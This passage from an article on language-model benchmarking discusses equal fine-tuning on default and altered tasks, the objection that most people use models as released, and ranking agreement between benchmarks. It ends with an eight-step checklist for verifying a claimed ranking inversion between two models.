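Equal training has its own risks on altered tasks. Extra practice on only the default version could strengthen the habits the altered version is meant to expose. Practice on the altered version could defeat the purpose of the test, because the results of a model trained on thousands of base-9 sums no longer show whether it can apply a rule it has rarely used. A tester could avoid both problems by training the models on several other bases and keeping base 9 for the test.

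### The objection that people use models as released

Most users don't fine-tune a model before using it, so they benefit from one that is already better prepared for their work, whatever the reason. A test that removes this advantage would give them the wrong ranking. Zhang accepts this in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, writing that ordinary leaderboards show which model works best immediately, while rankings after equal training show which adapts best to new data.

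The objection is right about the user's own task, but the default benchmark may still be a poor guide to that task, because practice that helps on the benchmark may not help elsewhere. The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52, so a user who chose between two of these models for one benchmark's task by their scores on another would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

Equal training doesn't solve that user's problem either. The higher tau of 0.76 compares rankings of fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show that those rankings predict how the released models would rank on a new task. Someone who plans to use a model without fine-tuning should test it that way, on questions like their own. Equal training is more useful to a company that will fine-tune the model anyway, and to a researcher who wants to know why two models changed places. But it is expensive, many benchmarks have no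 training questions, and some developers don't allow customers to fine-tune their models.

### How to check a claimed inversion

1. Look at the range of scores first. If both models are close to 100% or to guessing under either condition, use harder or easier questions before comparing them.
2. Read a sample of the answers marked wrong. A model may have lost its place because the marking program rejected its format.
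3. Line up the two models' answers to the same questions, and calculate each lead with its paired standard error. If there are several versions of a question, resample them together. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can do this and can estimate how many questions a test needs.
4. Require both leads to be significant in opposite directions. If only the difference in drops is significant, report that one model lost more.
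5. Allow for the number of pairs searched. If the pair was chosen because it flipped, test it again on new questions.
6. If either lead is too small to establish, add questions. Repeated answers also help, but they can't make up for a small set of questions.
7. Repeat both conditions with other wordings and another prompt format. If the default order changes too, the original ranking may have been the unreliable one.
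8. To find the cause, train both models equally on each condition where possible and test again. To choose a model for use as released, skip this step and give more weight to the condition closest to the intended work.
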